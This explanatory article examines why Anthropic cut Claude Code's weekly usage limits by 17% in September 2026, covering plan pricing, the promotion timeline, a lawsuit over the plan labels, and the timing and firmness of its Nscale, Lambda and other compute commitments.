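# Why Anthropic rationed Claude Code in September 2026 despite $80 billion in computing deals

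## What are Claude Code's usage limits, and what is a compute commitment?

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. A coding agent is a model that works on a software task by itself over many steps, reading files, running commands and checking the results. A programmer might ask it, in ordinary language, to write tests for the login code, run them and fix whatever fails. When a test fails, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code* product page, the agent reads the errors, changes the code and runs the tests again until they all pass. Users can also start several agents at once on different parts of a job, according to Anthropic's *Overview* of the tool. They can also schedule work to run on Anthropic's machines while their own computers are off, so one person can keep Claude Code running unattended all night.

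For each step, the model runs on specialized chips in a data center, not on the programmer's laptop. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and Anthropic measures usage in tokens too. Running a finished model to answer users is called inference, and making a new model is called training. Both require chips.

### Flat subscriptions and consumption pricing

Claude's free plan does not include Claude Code. Individuals get it with one of three flat monthly subscriptions, and small organizations get it by buying a Team plan seat for each named user. Anthropic states the usage allowances on its individual plans as multiples of the allowance on Pro, the cheapest.

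| Plan | Price per month (US) | Use per five hours | Use per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1× | 1× |
| Max | $100 | 5× | 5× |
| Ultra | $200 | no limit for verified accounts | 10× |
| Team, Standard seat | $25, or $20 on annual billing | 1.25× | limited, no multiple given |
| Team, Premium seat | $125, or $100 on annual billing | 6.25× | limited, no multiple given |

The Pro and Max prices come from Anthropic's help pages on the Pro plan and *What is the Max plan?*, and the Team figures come from Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?*. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that "Max 5x" became Max and "Max 20x" became Ultra at the end of October 2026, with prices and weekly allowances unchanged. In September, the $200 plan was therefore still called Max 20x, although its weekly allowance appears to have been ten times Pro's. On all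 three individual plans, each $20 a month buys one Pro plan's worth of weekly use, so heavy users get no bulk discount on their weekly allowance.

Larger businesses are mostly on consumption pricing, which charges for the amount used instead of covering it with a flat price. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* says that a company currently pays a fee for each seat, which includes no usage, and then pays for every token on top. Some older Enterprise contracts still have flat-price seats with a usage allowance, but Anthropic is moving these customers to consumption pricing as their contracts come up for renewal. Independent developers can also pay by the token through an account on Anthropic's developer console.

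Flat plans need usage limits because a Pro subscriber who doubles their use still pays $20, while Anthropic has to provide the chips for the extra use. A business on consumption pricing that doubles its use pays twice as much for tokens.

### The five-hour limit and the weekly limit

In September 2026, every paid subscription had a five-hour limit and a weekly limit. The five-hour limit caps use within a five-hour window. According to Anthropic's help pages, the window starts with the subscriber's first message, and the full allowance returns five hours later. The weekly limit caps total use over seven days and resets at a fixed day and time that Anthropic assigns to each account.

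Jeroen Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, explains that the five-hour limit stops short, intense bursts of use, while the weekly limit stops heavy use that goes on for days. For example, a developer who sets five agents to work on a big rewrite on Tuesday afternoon might run out of allowance before the five-hour window ends and have to wait an hour or two. Another developer on the same plan, who runs a single agent at a moderate pace day and night, may never reach the five-hour limit. But a week has more than 33 five-hour windows, so that developer may use up the weekly allowance by Friday, and waiting for a new five-hour window would not restore it.

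Work counts against both the five-hour and weekly limits at the same time. A big enough burst can therefore use up the week's allowance before the five-hour window resets, which surprises people who have only ever reached the five-hour limit, according to ccclub's *Claude Code limits, explained* (2026), a guide from the maker of a small usage-tracking tool. Anthropic can also change either limit separately. In the summer of 2026, it temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limit and left the five-hour limit unchanged, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026).

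Anthropic doesn't publish its limits in tokens, so it is harder to say how much work fits inside one. Subscribers see only the percentage they have used. How fast it rises depends on the model they choose, the effort level they set and the length of the conversation. Length matters a lot because the model processes the earlier text again with each new turn, and Anthropic's newest models can hold up to a million tokens in one conversation. Chatting with Claude on the web counts toward the same limit as using Claude Code. Some plans also have a separate weekly cap on Fable, one of Anthropic's models.

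A subscriber who reaches a limit can wait for the reset, move to a bigger plan, or buy usage credits and continue at a metered price instead of the flat one. Anthropic reserves the right on its help page to adjust limits "to manage capacity and ensure fair access to all users".

### Why Anthropic introduced weekly limits in 2025

Until August 2025, Claude Code subscribers had only the five-hour limit. Anthropic announced the weekly limit on July 28, 2025, and it took effect on August 28. In the announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic wrote that some of Claude Code's biggest fans were running it "continuously in the background, 24/7", and that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". It estimated that the new limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Anthropic also complained of abuse such as account sharing, according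 to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025).

Anthropic published rough estimates of each plan's weekly limits, which Vonk collected. Pro subscribers would get 40 to 80 hours of Sonnet 4, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. The $100 plan allowed 140 to 280 hours of Sonnet 4, and the $200 plan 240 to 480. A week has 168 hours, so someone running one agent at a time could not reach even the low figure for the $200 plan. The limits for Opus 4, the larger and more expensive model, were much lower, at 15 to 35 hours on the $100 plan and 24 to 40 on the $200 plan. Someone who used Opus for a full working week could well reach those limits.

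Many developers objected, and some complained in VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* that Anthropic was punishing many people for what a few had done. The 5% figure was Anthropic's own estimate, and Vonk points out that the company has never updated it. The models and the way people use Claude Code have changed since, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many subscribers reached the weekly limit in 2026.

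Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for limiting usage in 2025. It cited "unprecedented demand", which concerns how many chips it had, and users who were "very costly to support", which concerns money. A weekly limit helps with both, so outsiders can't tell from the limit alone which problem the company has.

### Capacity in dollars and in megawatts

Anthropic has tied the limits to its supply of chips. When it raised several limits in May 2026, it credited a new agreement with SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns large AI data centers, along with other recent deals. It announced the changes in a post titled *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

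Companies describe deals like this in dollars or in megawatts (MW), a unit of electrical power; 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). The industry measures a data center's size in megawatts because a site can run only as many chips as its electricity supply allows, whatever their type. According to Vonk, the May 2026 deal brought more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, the type of chip on which many AI models run. That is roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, about what a hair dryer draws, though the chip may run all day.

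Each unit leaves out some information. A dollar total, for example, does not show how many chips the money buys, when they will arrive, or how firm the promise is. The SpaceX agreement shows how much the firmness of a promise can matter. According to the terms Willison (2026) quoted from SpaceX's share-sale filing, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a lower rate in May and June 2026, but either side may end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Payments over the full term would total as much as $45 billion, but the notice period guarantees only about three months of them, or $3.75 billion.

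A figure in megawatts doesn't include the price or how much work the chips can do. Newer chips usually process more tokens on the same electricity. The figure may also be a maximum. *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile of Anthropic by the investment firm InterCapital, lists an April 2026 agreement under which Anthropic will spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for "up to" 5 GW. In the same month, Anthropic arranged for about 3.5 GW of Google's chips through the chip designer Broadcom, to be supplied from 2027 to 2031. Anthropic did not have either amount of computing in the month it signed. To know what a deal did for users in a given week, one also needs the number of megawatts switched on by then, which companies announce much less often.

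### Promised money and live capacity

A compute commitment is a contract to pay in future years for computing capacity that may not exist yet. Many commitments are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer owes the money even if it does not use the capacity. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic disclosed the scale of its commitments in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports at least $121.3 billion owed to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, all of it due regardless of use. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

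Besides those three cloud giants, Anthropic buys from specialist cloud providers, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, often in buildings that others develop. An amendment of November 10 put Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that sum, $70.7 billion, or less than 8%, falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) bases its count on the October version of the filing. These totals are useful for judging how much Anthropic has staked on future demand, but they hardly help in estimating how many people it could serve in September.

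Anthropic can use only its live capacity, meaning chips that are installed, powered and able to serve users or train models now. Its compute commitments can be far larger. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that, as of June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Under US accounting rules, a lease starts on the day the owner makes the property or equipment available to the tenant, so Anthropic could not yet use anything those leases covered. Anthropic rents nearly all of its computing and spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, so it had little of its own to fall back on.

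Kahn (2026) also stressed, in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, that Anthropic owes its suppliers for years ahead, while its customers can leave at any time. That gives Anthropic a reason to be careful about how much computing it commits to buy, but not to leave chips unused once they are running.

News reports in late August 2026 said that Anthropic had agreed to pay two specialist cloud providers, Nscale and Lambda, a combined $80 billion for computing capacity over six years. Why, then, did it cut subscribers' weekly Claude Code limits on September 14 by 17% from their level at the time?

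## What exactly did Anthropic cut in September 2026?

In a promotion from May 13 to September 13, 2026, Anthropic let most paying subscribers use 50% more Claude Code each week than their plans normally allowed. On September 14 it cut the increase to 25% and made it permanent. Subscribers could then use less each week than in August but more than in April, so people still disagree about whether to call the change a cut or a raise.

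### From the May increases to the September change

Anthropic first loosened the five-hour limit, permanently doubling it on May 6 for the Pro, Max and Team plans and for Enterprise contracts with flat-price seats. Subscribers could now get more done in one afternoon, but their weekly allowance stayed the same, so someone who used every five-hour window in full would reach the weekly limit in half as many windows.

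A week later Anthropic raised the weekly limit too, this time as a promotion due to end on July 13. It then moved the end date four times. In the table, 100 stands for the standard weekly limit before the promotion.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|
| May 6 | Doubled the five-hour limit permanently | 100 |
| May 13 | Started the 50% promotion, to end July 13 | 150 |
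| By July 13 | Moved the end date to July 19 | 150 |
| By July 18 | Moved the end date to August 19 | 150 |
| August 18 | Moved the end date to August 31 | 150 |
| August 29 | Extended the promotion through September 13 and announced the new permanent limit | 150 |
| September 14 | Brought in the new permanent limit | 125 |
| October 30 | Began to lift the five-hour limit on the $200 plan | 125 |

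Anthropic announced both August extensions within two days of the promotion's end, so subscribers had little notice of how much they could use the following week. Anthropic explained on its help page that without an extension, weekly limits would return to their standard levels, and subscribers' plans and bills would stay the same.

The short extensions suggested to Vonk that someone at Anthropic was reassessing every few weeks how much use it could hand out. A company has to honor a permanent increase even on its busiest day, but it can let a promotion expire. Vonk also points out that the permanent change of May 6 came with the SpaceX deal, while the weekly promotion came with no similar supply of computing. The short extensions would make sense if Anthropic was unsure how many chips it would have, but also if it was unsure how much the extra use would cost.

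The programming blogger paddo (2026), in *The Raise That Is a Cut*, suggests a different motive. In July, Anthropic put its Fable 5 model on metered pricing and reversed the decision within two weeks. Paddo thinks Anthropic could not also end the promotion that month, and that each later extension was easier than arguing with its users. This is an outsider's guess, though the dates fit.

The August 18 notice matters most for explaining the cut. In it, according to Vonk, Anthropic said it hoped to make the higher weekly limit permanent, but warned that strong demand for its models might make capacity tight over the coming weeks. Eleven days later it announced a permanent increase half as large as the promotional one. *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled on the new level after evaluating how much Claude Code capacity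 it could sustainably provide. "Sustainably" could refer to the number of chips or to the money Anthropic spends on each subscriber.

### Up 25% or down 17%

The 25% increase and 17% decrease in Anthropic's announcement describe the same new limit from different starting points. The new limit of 125 is 25% higher than the old standard of 100. It is also lower than the 150 that subscribers had in August, by 25 ÷ 150, or 16.7%, which Anthropic rounded to 17%. If Anthropic had let the promotion lapse completely, the limit would have fallen from 150 to 100, a drop of 33.3%.

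A developer working at a steady pace in August might have used up the weekly allowance just as the week ended. At the same pace after September 14, the allowance would run out after five days and 20 hours. At the old standard level, it would have run out after four days and 16 hours. A developer who used only half of the August allowance would have noticed no difference.

For the same reason, a 17% lower limit does not mean Anthropic processed 17% fewer tokens for its subscribers. The lower limit saved computing only on people who would otherwise have exceeded it. Anthropic has not published how many people that was or what share of total use they accounted for.

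For people who used their full allowance, paddo argues, the weekly limit is really the price. The public price of a flat subscription is awkward to change, so the company can adjust what subscribers get for it instead. After September 14, a subscriber who used everything paid the same $100 or $200 for five-sixths of the work, which made each unit of work 20% more expensive. The French trade publication Le Monde Informatique, in *Claude Code : ses limites hebdomadaires actuelles réduites de 17 %*, said that the change was not, strictly speaking, a price increase. But it noted that a team that had planned its work around the promotion would have to use less, accept more interruptions or buy more capacity.

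Anthropic published no token figures for the new limit, as Saini noted, so outsiders can't convert it into an amount of work.

### Which plans and products the cut affected

The promotion and the cut both applied to subscribers on Pro, Max and Team, and to companies whose older Enterprise contracts still had flat-price seats. Businesses on consumption pricing had no weekly allowance, so the cut fell only on customers whose extra use, within their limits, brought Anthropic no extra revenue. That would make sense if Anthropic was short of chips and wanted to protect its best-paying work, but also if it simply wanted to spend less on its subscribers.

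The cut affected only Claude Code, but it applied everywhere people use it: in the terminal, in code editors, in the desktop app and on the web. The promotion had excluded Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, and ordinary conversations with Claude, so neither lost anything when it ended. Chat and Claude Code normally count toward the same limit, and Anthropic's terms for the promotion don't explain how it added extra usage for Claude Code alone.

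The five-hour limit did not change in September. Subscribers kept the doubled allowance from May, so they could work as intensively as before but would reach their weekly limit sooner.

### The dispute over the announcement

On August 29, Anthropic announced in two posts from its developer account on X that Claude Code's weekly limits would change on September 14. In the first, it wrote that "we're permanently raising standard weekly limits in Claude Code by 25%". In the second, it wrote that "this works out to a 17% reduction" from the limits in place that day. Anthropic added that it was working on changes that would make it "feel like you're getting more from Claude".

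The software developer Manton Reece (2026) called this "the most convoluted way possible" to announce a change, and had to read it several times before realizing it was bad news. Saini's report mentioned an increase in its headline and the reduction only further down. On X, the first post received a Community Note, a correction or added context written by other users, and had 5.4 million views when paddo wrote about it on September 4. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, called the announcement "doublespeak" and "a straightforward lie".

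Anthropic disclosed the reduction from the start, but put the 17% figure in the second post of its thread, where it was less prominent. Some reports said that Anthropic had deleted its original post and admitted the reduction only in a new one. paddo checked and found that the original post was still up and that both posts had the same timestamp.

One can reasonably argue that a promotion simply ended. Anthropic gave an end date every time and said in writing that the limits would go back down. Some customers planned for that. Vonk, writing in August, kept the jobs that had to run every week within the standard limit and used the promotional extra for experiments. Subscribers got 25% more than Anthropic had promised for September.

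But the promotion lasted four months, and paddo argues that by late August users thought of 150 as their normal limit and ignored the end date because it kept moving. Anyone who first subscribed in June or July had never had a lower limit. After September 14, these customers paid the same price for less usage.

Anthropic cut the weekly limit from 150 to 125, after offering 150 for four months and saying it hoped to continue. It does not seem to have broken a promise, because the only level it had promised beyond the promotion was 100.

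### How some users rationed their week

A few users have publicly described how they work around the weekly limit. Vonk schedules heavy jobs for just after the weekly reset, when the full allowance is available for an agent that may spend two hours working through a large codebase. Over the summer, Vonk settled on a fixed morning each week for these jobs. Vonk also checks the usage display at the start of the week so that an agent doesn't stop halfway through a task.

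Others spread their work over several subscriptions. One Hacker News commenter cited by paddo pays $800 a month for several $200 accounts and estimates that the same tokens would cost about $12,000 at Anthropic's metered prices. paddo also describes professionals who subscribe to three or four AI companies and are loyal to none. A lower limit at Anthropic would push such people to use a rival's coding agent more.

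The complaint in *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) quotes more subscribers' accounts, all from before the September cut. One subscriber had moved from the $100 plan to the $200 plan and reached 50% of the weekly limit in less than 36 hours. Another, who ran only one copy of Claude Code at a time, had used half of the week's allowance by the third day. The plaintiff, Karl Kahn, found that fully using one five-hour window could take 15% of the weekly allowance. At that rate, the allowance would run out in fewer than seven full windows, or about 33 of the week's 168 hours. Kahn had to stop work, ration it or pay for more.

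These accounts show what rationing is like for heavy users, but not how common it is. People who never reach a limit have little reason to write about it, and lawyers pick the complaints that help their case.

### The lawsuit over "5x" and "20x"

Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, D.C. (not the Kahn who wrote about Anthropic's S-1), sued the company in federal court in San Francisco on June 14, 2026. The lawsuit is about how Anthropic labeled its plans. It predates the September cut by three months but concerns the same weekly limits.

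At the time, Anthropic sold its $100 plan as Max 5x and its $200 plan as Max 20x, and invited customers to "Choose 5x or 20x more usage than Pro". Those multiples applied to the five-hour limit. When Anthropic launched the Max plans in April 2025, there was no weekly limit. It added one that August, set the Max plans' weekly allowances at lower multiples of Pro's, and kept the labels.

Kahn's lawyers calculated the weekly multiples by comparing three estimates for Sonnet 4, in hours, that Anthropic had emailed to subscribers in July 2025. Each subscriber had received only the estimate for their own plan.

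| Plan | Anthropic's estimate, hours per week | Hours if the label applied to the week | Actual multiple of Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 40–80 | 40–80 | 1× |
| Max 5x | 140–280 | 200–400 | 3.5× |
| Max 20x | 240–480 | 800–1,600 | 6× |

By these figures, a customer who moved from the $100 plan to the $200 plan paid twice as much for about 1.7 times as many hours of Sonnet 4 and 1.1 to 1.6 times as many hours of Opus 4. Anthropic's sign-up page nevertheless advertised the $200 plan with the words "Save 50%". According to *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC*, Sonnet 4 cost slightly more per hour on the $200 plan (9 to 19 cents) than on the $100 plan (8 to 16 cents).

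The calculation relied on rough estimates that were nearly a year old when Kahn sued. The complaint also says that the $200 plan gave six to eight times as much use as Pro overall, but the Opus part of that range is partly an assumption. Anthropic had published no Opus hours for Pro, so the lawyers used one-fifth of the Max 5x figure, even though they were disputing the "5x" label. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic put the $200 plan's weekly allowance at ten times Pro's, which is more than the complaint found but still half of what the plan's label suggested. The September cut didn't change these ratios, because it lowered every plan's Claude Code limit by the same percentage.

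Some users had misunderstood the labels. *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* (Engadget, 2026) quotes a Reddit commenter who had believed that the plan included 20 times the weekly use and learned otherwise from a Reddit post. Engadget reported that a group of subscribers filed another class-action complaint on September 8. Monica Vaca, a lawyer for both Kahn and the group, said that customers had to click through several links to find out what the multiples meant.

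Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it had "never promised" fixed usage rates, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. It also argued that the multiples referred to a single five-hour session and that its website disclosed the weekly limits.

On November 6, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse granted Anthropic's motion to dismiss in part and denied it in part (*Order on Motion to Dismiss*). Tse found the advertising "plausibly misleading", as quoted in Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. Customers might take "20x" to mean use over a whole month, and the pages explaining the weekly limits were too far from the main sales pages to justify dismissing the case at this stage. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed these details from Reuters in *每月200美元却不是20倍？Anthropic这次要应诉了* (2026). Some consumer protection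 claims can continue, as can claims of negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract. Tse dismissed other claims but allowed the plaintiffs, Kahn and fellow subscriber Solomon Smith, to revise their complaint.

The ruling only lets the case continue. The court has not decided whether Anthropic misled anyone, and the lawsuit is still a proposed class action. Kahn wants it to cover everyone in the United States who has bought a Max plan from Anthropic's website or desktop app since April 9, 2025, a group that numbers in the thousands, according to the complaint.

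### The October change to the $200 plan

A week before the ruling, on October 30, Anthropic dropped both multiples from its plan names and renamed the $200 plan Ultra. The same day, it began removing the five-hour limit from verified Ultra accounts. Most existing subscribers had to do nothing, according to EconoTimes, but newer accounts could stay under the limit until Anthropic had checked them for fraud and abuse. The checks use information such as an account's payment history, according to the Chinese report *Claude Ultra取消已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026), also from 凤凰网. Subscribers on the $100 plan kept their five-hour limit.

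A verified Ultra subscriber can now run many agents at once without having to stop for a few hours. But the weekly allowance stayed the same, so the subscriber may use it up in a day or two.

In late October, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit on the plan with the heaviest users but left their weekly limit unchanged. The five-hour limit does more than the weekly one to stop users from crowding onto the chips at busy times, so its removal suggests that overload at those times was probably not Anthropic's main worry by then. Anthropic may have had more live capacity than in September, or it may have been more concerned with what these subscribers cost over a whole week.

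## What did the $80 billion buy, and when was it due?

The two deals reported in late August 2026 would give Anthropic about 810 MW of computing capacity for six years, with 460 MW in West Virginia and about 350 MW in Texas. None of it could serve Claude Code users in September, because the West Virginia site was due to open at the end of 2027, about 15 months after the cut, and the Texas site was still under development.

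The cut looked stranger than it was because Anthropic announced it between news reports of two computing deals. CNBC reported the Nscale deal on August 26, Anthropic announced the new weekly limit on August 29, and Reuters reported the Lambda deal on August 31.

### Nscale: 460 MW in West Virginia

Nscale is a London company that grew out of an Australian bitcoin miner in 2024. Sources at the companies told CNBC that Anthropic would pay Nscale $45 billion over six years for 460 MW of Nvidia chips at the Monarch Compute Campus in West Virginia (Kobie, 2026, in *Reports*). The chips are Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation, and Nscale expected the campus to start operating at the end of 2027.

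Nscale's spokesperson told Kobie that they could not confirm the details, and Anthropic had not replied at the time. eNCA's *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (2026) reports that a source confirmed the price, the term and the state to the news agency AFP. AFP and CNBC may have spoken to the same people, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent reports would be.

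Nscale also stood to gain from the publicity. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the news came out weeks before the company planned to list its shares in New York. Nscale filed for the listing in mid-September, according to *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026). The Anthropic contract was worth about three times the $14.6 billion at which investors had valued Nscale earlier in the year.

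### Lambda: about 350 MW in Texas

Anthropic reportedly signed a computing deal with Lambda, a specialist cloud provider in San Jose, California, whose investors include Nvidia. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) relies on one unnamed person familiar with the deal, who put the price at $35 billion and the site in Nueces County, Texas, where Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency miner, is developing a data center. AFP's source said the deal would last six years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*.

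Under the arrangement, Lambda installs Nvidia chips in Hut 8's building and rents them to Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026) puts the size at roughly 350 MW and jokingly credits the story to the "circular-deals dept." Nvidia has invested in Lambda, which will buy Nvidia's chips. The more practical problem for Anthropic is that it depends on several companies in a row. If Hut 8 finishes the building late, Lambda has nowhere to put the chips.

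The delivery date in Texas is harder to determine than the one in West Virginia. In its third-quarter results, published on November 4, Hut 8 (2026) described its contracted projects as advancing "toward delivery", which suggests they were unfinished. Anthropic generally arranges computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub. For a contract signed in August 2026, that would mean delivery between August 2027 and February 2028. The Nscale date falls inside this range, and the Texas site may well have had a similar one, but this is only an estimate.

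### The price of a megawatt for a year

The two deals differ in size, but their prices are very close once they are divided by the years and megawatts.

| | Nscale | Lambda | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported price | $45 billion | $35 billion | $80 billion |
| Term | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Size | 460 MW | about 350 MW | about 810 MW |
| Average per year | $7.5 billion | $5.8 billion | $13.3 billion |
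| Average per megawatt per year | $16.3 million | $16.7 million | $16.5 million |

The last line is the yearly average divided by the megawatts, so for Nscale it is $7.5 billion ÷ 460. The price covers the chips, the building, the staff and the supplier's profit as well as electricity. If the chips ran at full power all year, Anthropic would pay about $1.90 for each kilowatt-hour they used. An American household pays roughly a tenth of that for electricity, so most of the money goes on the other items.

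Two suppliers charged almost the same price, which suggests that this was about the going rate for a long contract on Nvidia chips in the summer of 2026. The match could be partly luck, though, because the Texas figure is approximate and companies count megawatts differently. Some count only the power that reaches the computers, while others include cooling and the rest of the site. The average also assumes that all the chips arrive on the first day. Large sites usually open in stages, so the first year's bill would probably be smaller.

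Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sean, or about $39 billion at a yearly rate. The two deals would increase that by $13.3 billion a year, or about a third.

### How firm the two deals were

In its amended S-1, Anthropic listed $34.9 billion for Lambda and up to $44.6 billion for Nscale, which nearly matched the figures from the unnamed sources. It also disclosed conditions that the August reports had given little indication of.

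Nscale's contract requires it to use "best efforts" to obtain the financing to build, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a close reading of the November 2 filing. That term obliges a company to try hard, but not to succeed. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Patience, who writes about the AI industry, noted that Nscale had yet to find the financing.

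The Lambda deal was at more immediate risk. As of November 2, $34.9 billion of the commitment would end if Lambda failed to secure a lease on its facility. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing that Lambda had missed a deadline. Anthropic now had the right to cancel, but said it did not currently intend to.

Accounts differ on which deadline Lambda missed. 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes it as the date for completing the data center. Patience describes it as a lease deadline. A lease deadline is more plausible because it matches the condition in the earlier filing, and because it is hard to believe anyone expected a 350 MW data center to be finished within about ten weeks of the first news of the deal.

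The Nscale and Lambda deals both seem to belong to a group of commitments that Anthropic counted separately. These were contracts that one side could still end, or that depended on the supplier first getting financing, facilities or permits. At the start of November, they made up about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion total. Nscale and Lambda together would make up about 37% of the group.

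Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic expected to pay only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027. This also gives a rough earliest date for the Texas site. If the whole site had opened in January 2027, Lambda's bills alone, at $5.8 billion a year, would have slightly exceeded $4.3 billion by that September. Anthropic therefore can't have been counting on all 350 MW before early 2027, and it probably expected them a good deal later.

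Anthropic and Nscale also discussed a second deal in October. The Nscale figure in the November filing is about the size of the first deal alone, so they had apparently not signed another contract by then.

### What Anthropic had promised its other suppliers

The two deals make up about 9% of what Anthropic had committed to spend. The table shows the largest commitments that are public. Sean lists the amounts and periods for the three big clouds, and Forlini gives the SpaceX and Anthropic Direct figures.

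| Supplier or program | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 |
| Anthropic Direct, rent | $125.2 billion | five-year leases |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | six years, from late 2027 |
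| Lambda | $34.9 billion | six years, start uncertain |

If none of these lines overlap, they add up to about $601 billion, or two-thirds of the $895.4 billion. The rest includes long-term arrangements for power and buildings, and a contract with the chip designer AMD that depends on agreement over prices, financing and other terms.

The minimums were also still changing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and its amendment. Anthropic expects to need more of Google's AI chips (TPUs) from 2028 to 2031. It estimates that these will cost $125 billion to $150 billion, but leaves the estimate out of its table of obligations.

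The contracts' start dates help explain the September rationing more than their totals do. Anthropic signed its Microsoft contract in November 2025, but the minimum-spending period began only in November 2026, two months after the cut. The Google and Amazon periods had begun in the spring, soon after Anthropic signed. Both companies already ran large clouds, which may be why they could start so quickly. But an early start date does not mean all the capacity arrives at once. Amazon's minimum is spread over ten years, and an even split would be only about $11 billion a year.

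Anthropic's payment schedule shows that the contracts it covers would add capacity gradually, most of it after 2026. Cape Fear Advisors found $5.2 billion of longer-term commitments due in the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion in 2027 (an average of $7.3 billion a quarter) and $44.4 billion in 2028 ($11.1 billion a quarter). These amounts understate the total because they leave out SpaceX and the leases that had not yet started.

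The $80 billion in deals with Nscale and Lambda would supply 810 MW, a small part of Anthropic's planned computing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter about the AI industry, puts Anthropic's total at 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. The two deals would be about 5% of the 2028 figure.

### Anthropic Direct

Under a newer program called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself, instead of renting computing from a cloud company, and puts them in buildings reserved for its use. Its partners, including the data center company Fluidstack, find the land and power, put up the buildings and manage them day to day. Anthropic will be a tenant, though news reports have described the plan as Anthropic setting up its own data centers.

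The main attraction is independence from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell computing to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's, according to Forlini. Anthropic also expects the direct route to be cheaper in the long run, and plans to use the new sites to replace the expensive computing it rents at short notice when demand is high.

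Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's strategy is to "secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", as quoted by Global Data Center Hub. Accelerators are AI chips. This is sensible because buildings take longer to arrange, and Anthropic can wait to see which chips are best. It has some choice, since it runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But the strategy also means that some of the money Anthropic has promised is for buildings that don't have chips yet.

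The contracts also vary widely in length. Anthropic's leases on equipment from Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and data center arrangements run for 20. Some of the planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic will pay whatever the fuel costs. It also guaranteed up to $500 million of a power contract for a U.S. data center company.

Suppliers are lending Anthropic some of the money. By Forlini's count, Broadcom may provide as much as $42 billion, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Broadcom's money comes as notes, a kind of loan, that cover Anthropic's chip rent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. This lets Anthropic use chips now and pay for some of them later, but only if the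 chips have already been built.

The first Anthropic Direct site began operating in 2026. Forlini says the program's contracts started around September 30, 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a site already open that year. September 30 is the last day of an accounting quarter, so it may be the date on which Anthropic counted the contracts.

### Why the published totals differ

Between mid-October and mid-November 2026, published totals for Anthropic's commitments ranged from $530 billion to $900.9 billion. Part of the difference comes from new contracts, but most comes from what each writer counted.

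| Total | Where it appeared | What it seems to count |
|---|---|---|
| $530 billion | Parekh, October 16 | Data center leases only |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, October 26 | $417 billion of contracts plus the estimate for Google chips from 2028 |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz, October 28 | Contracts in the first filing, including those signed after June |
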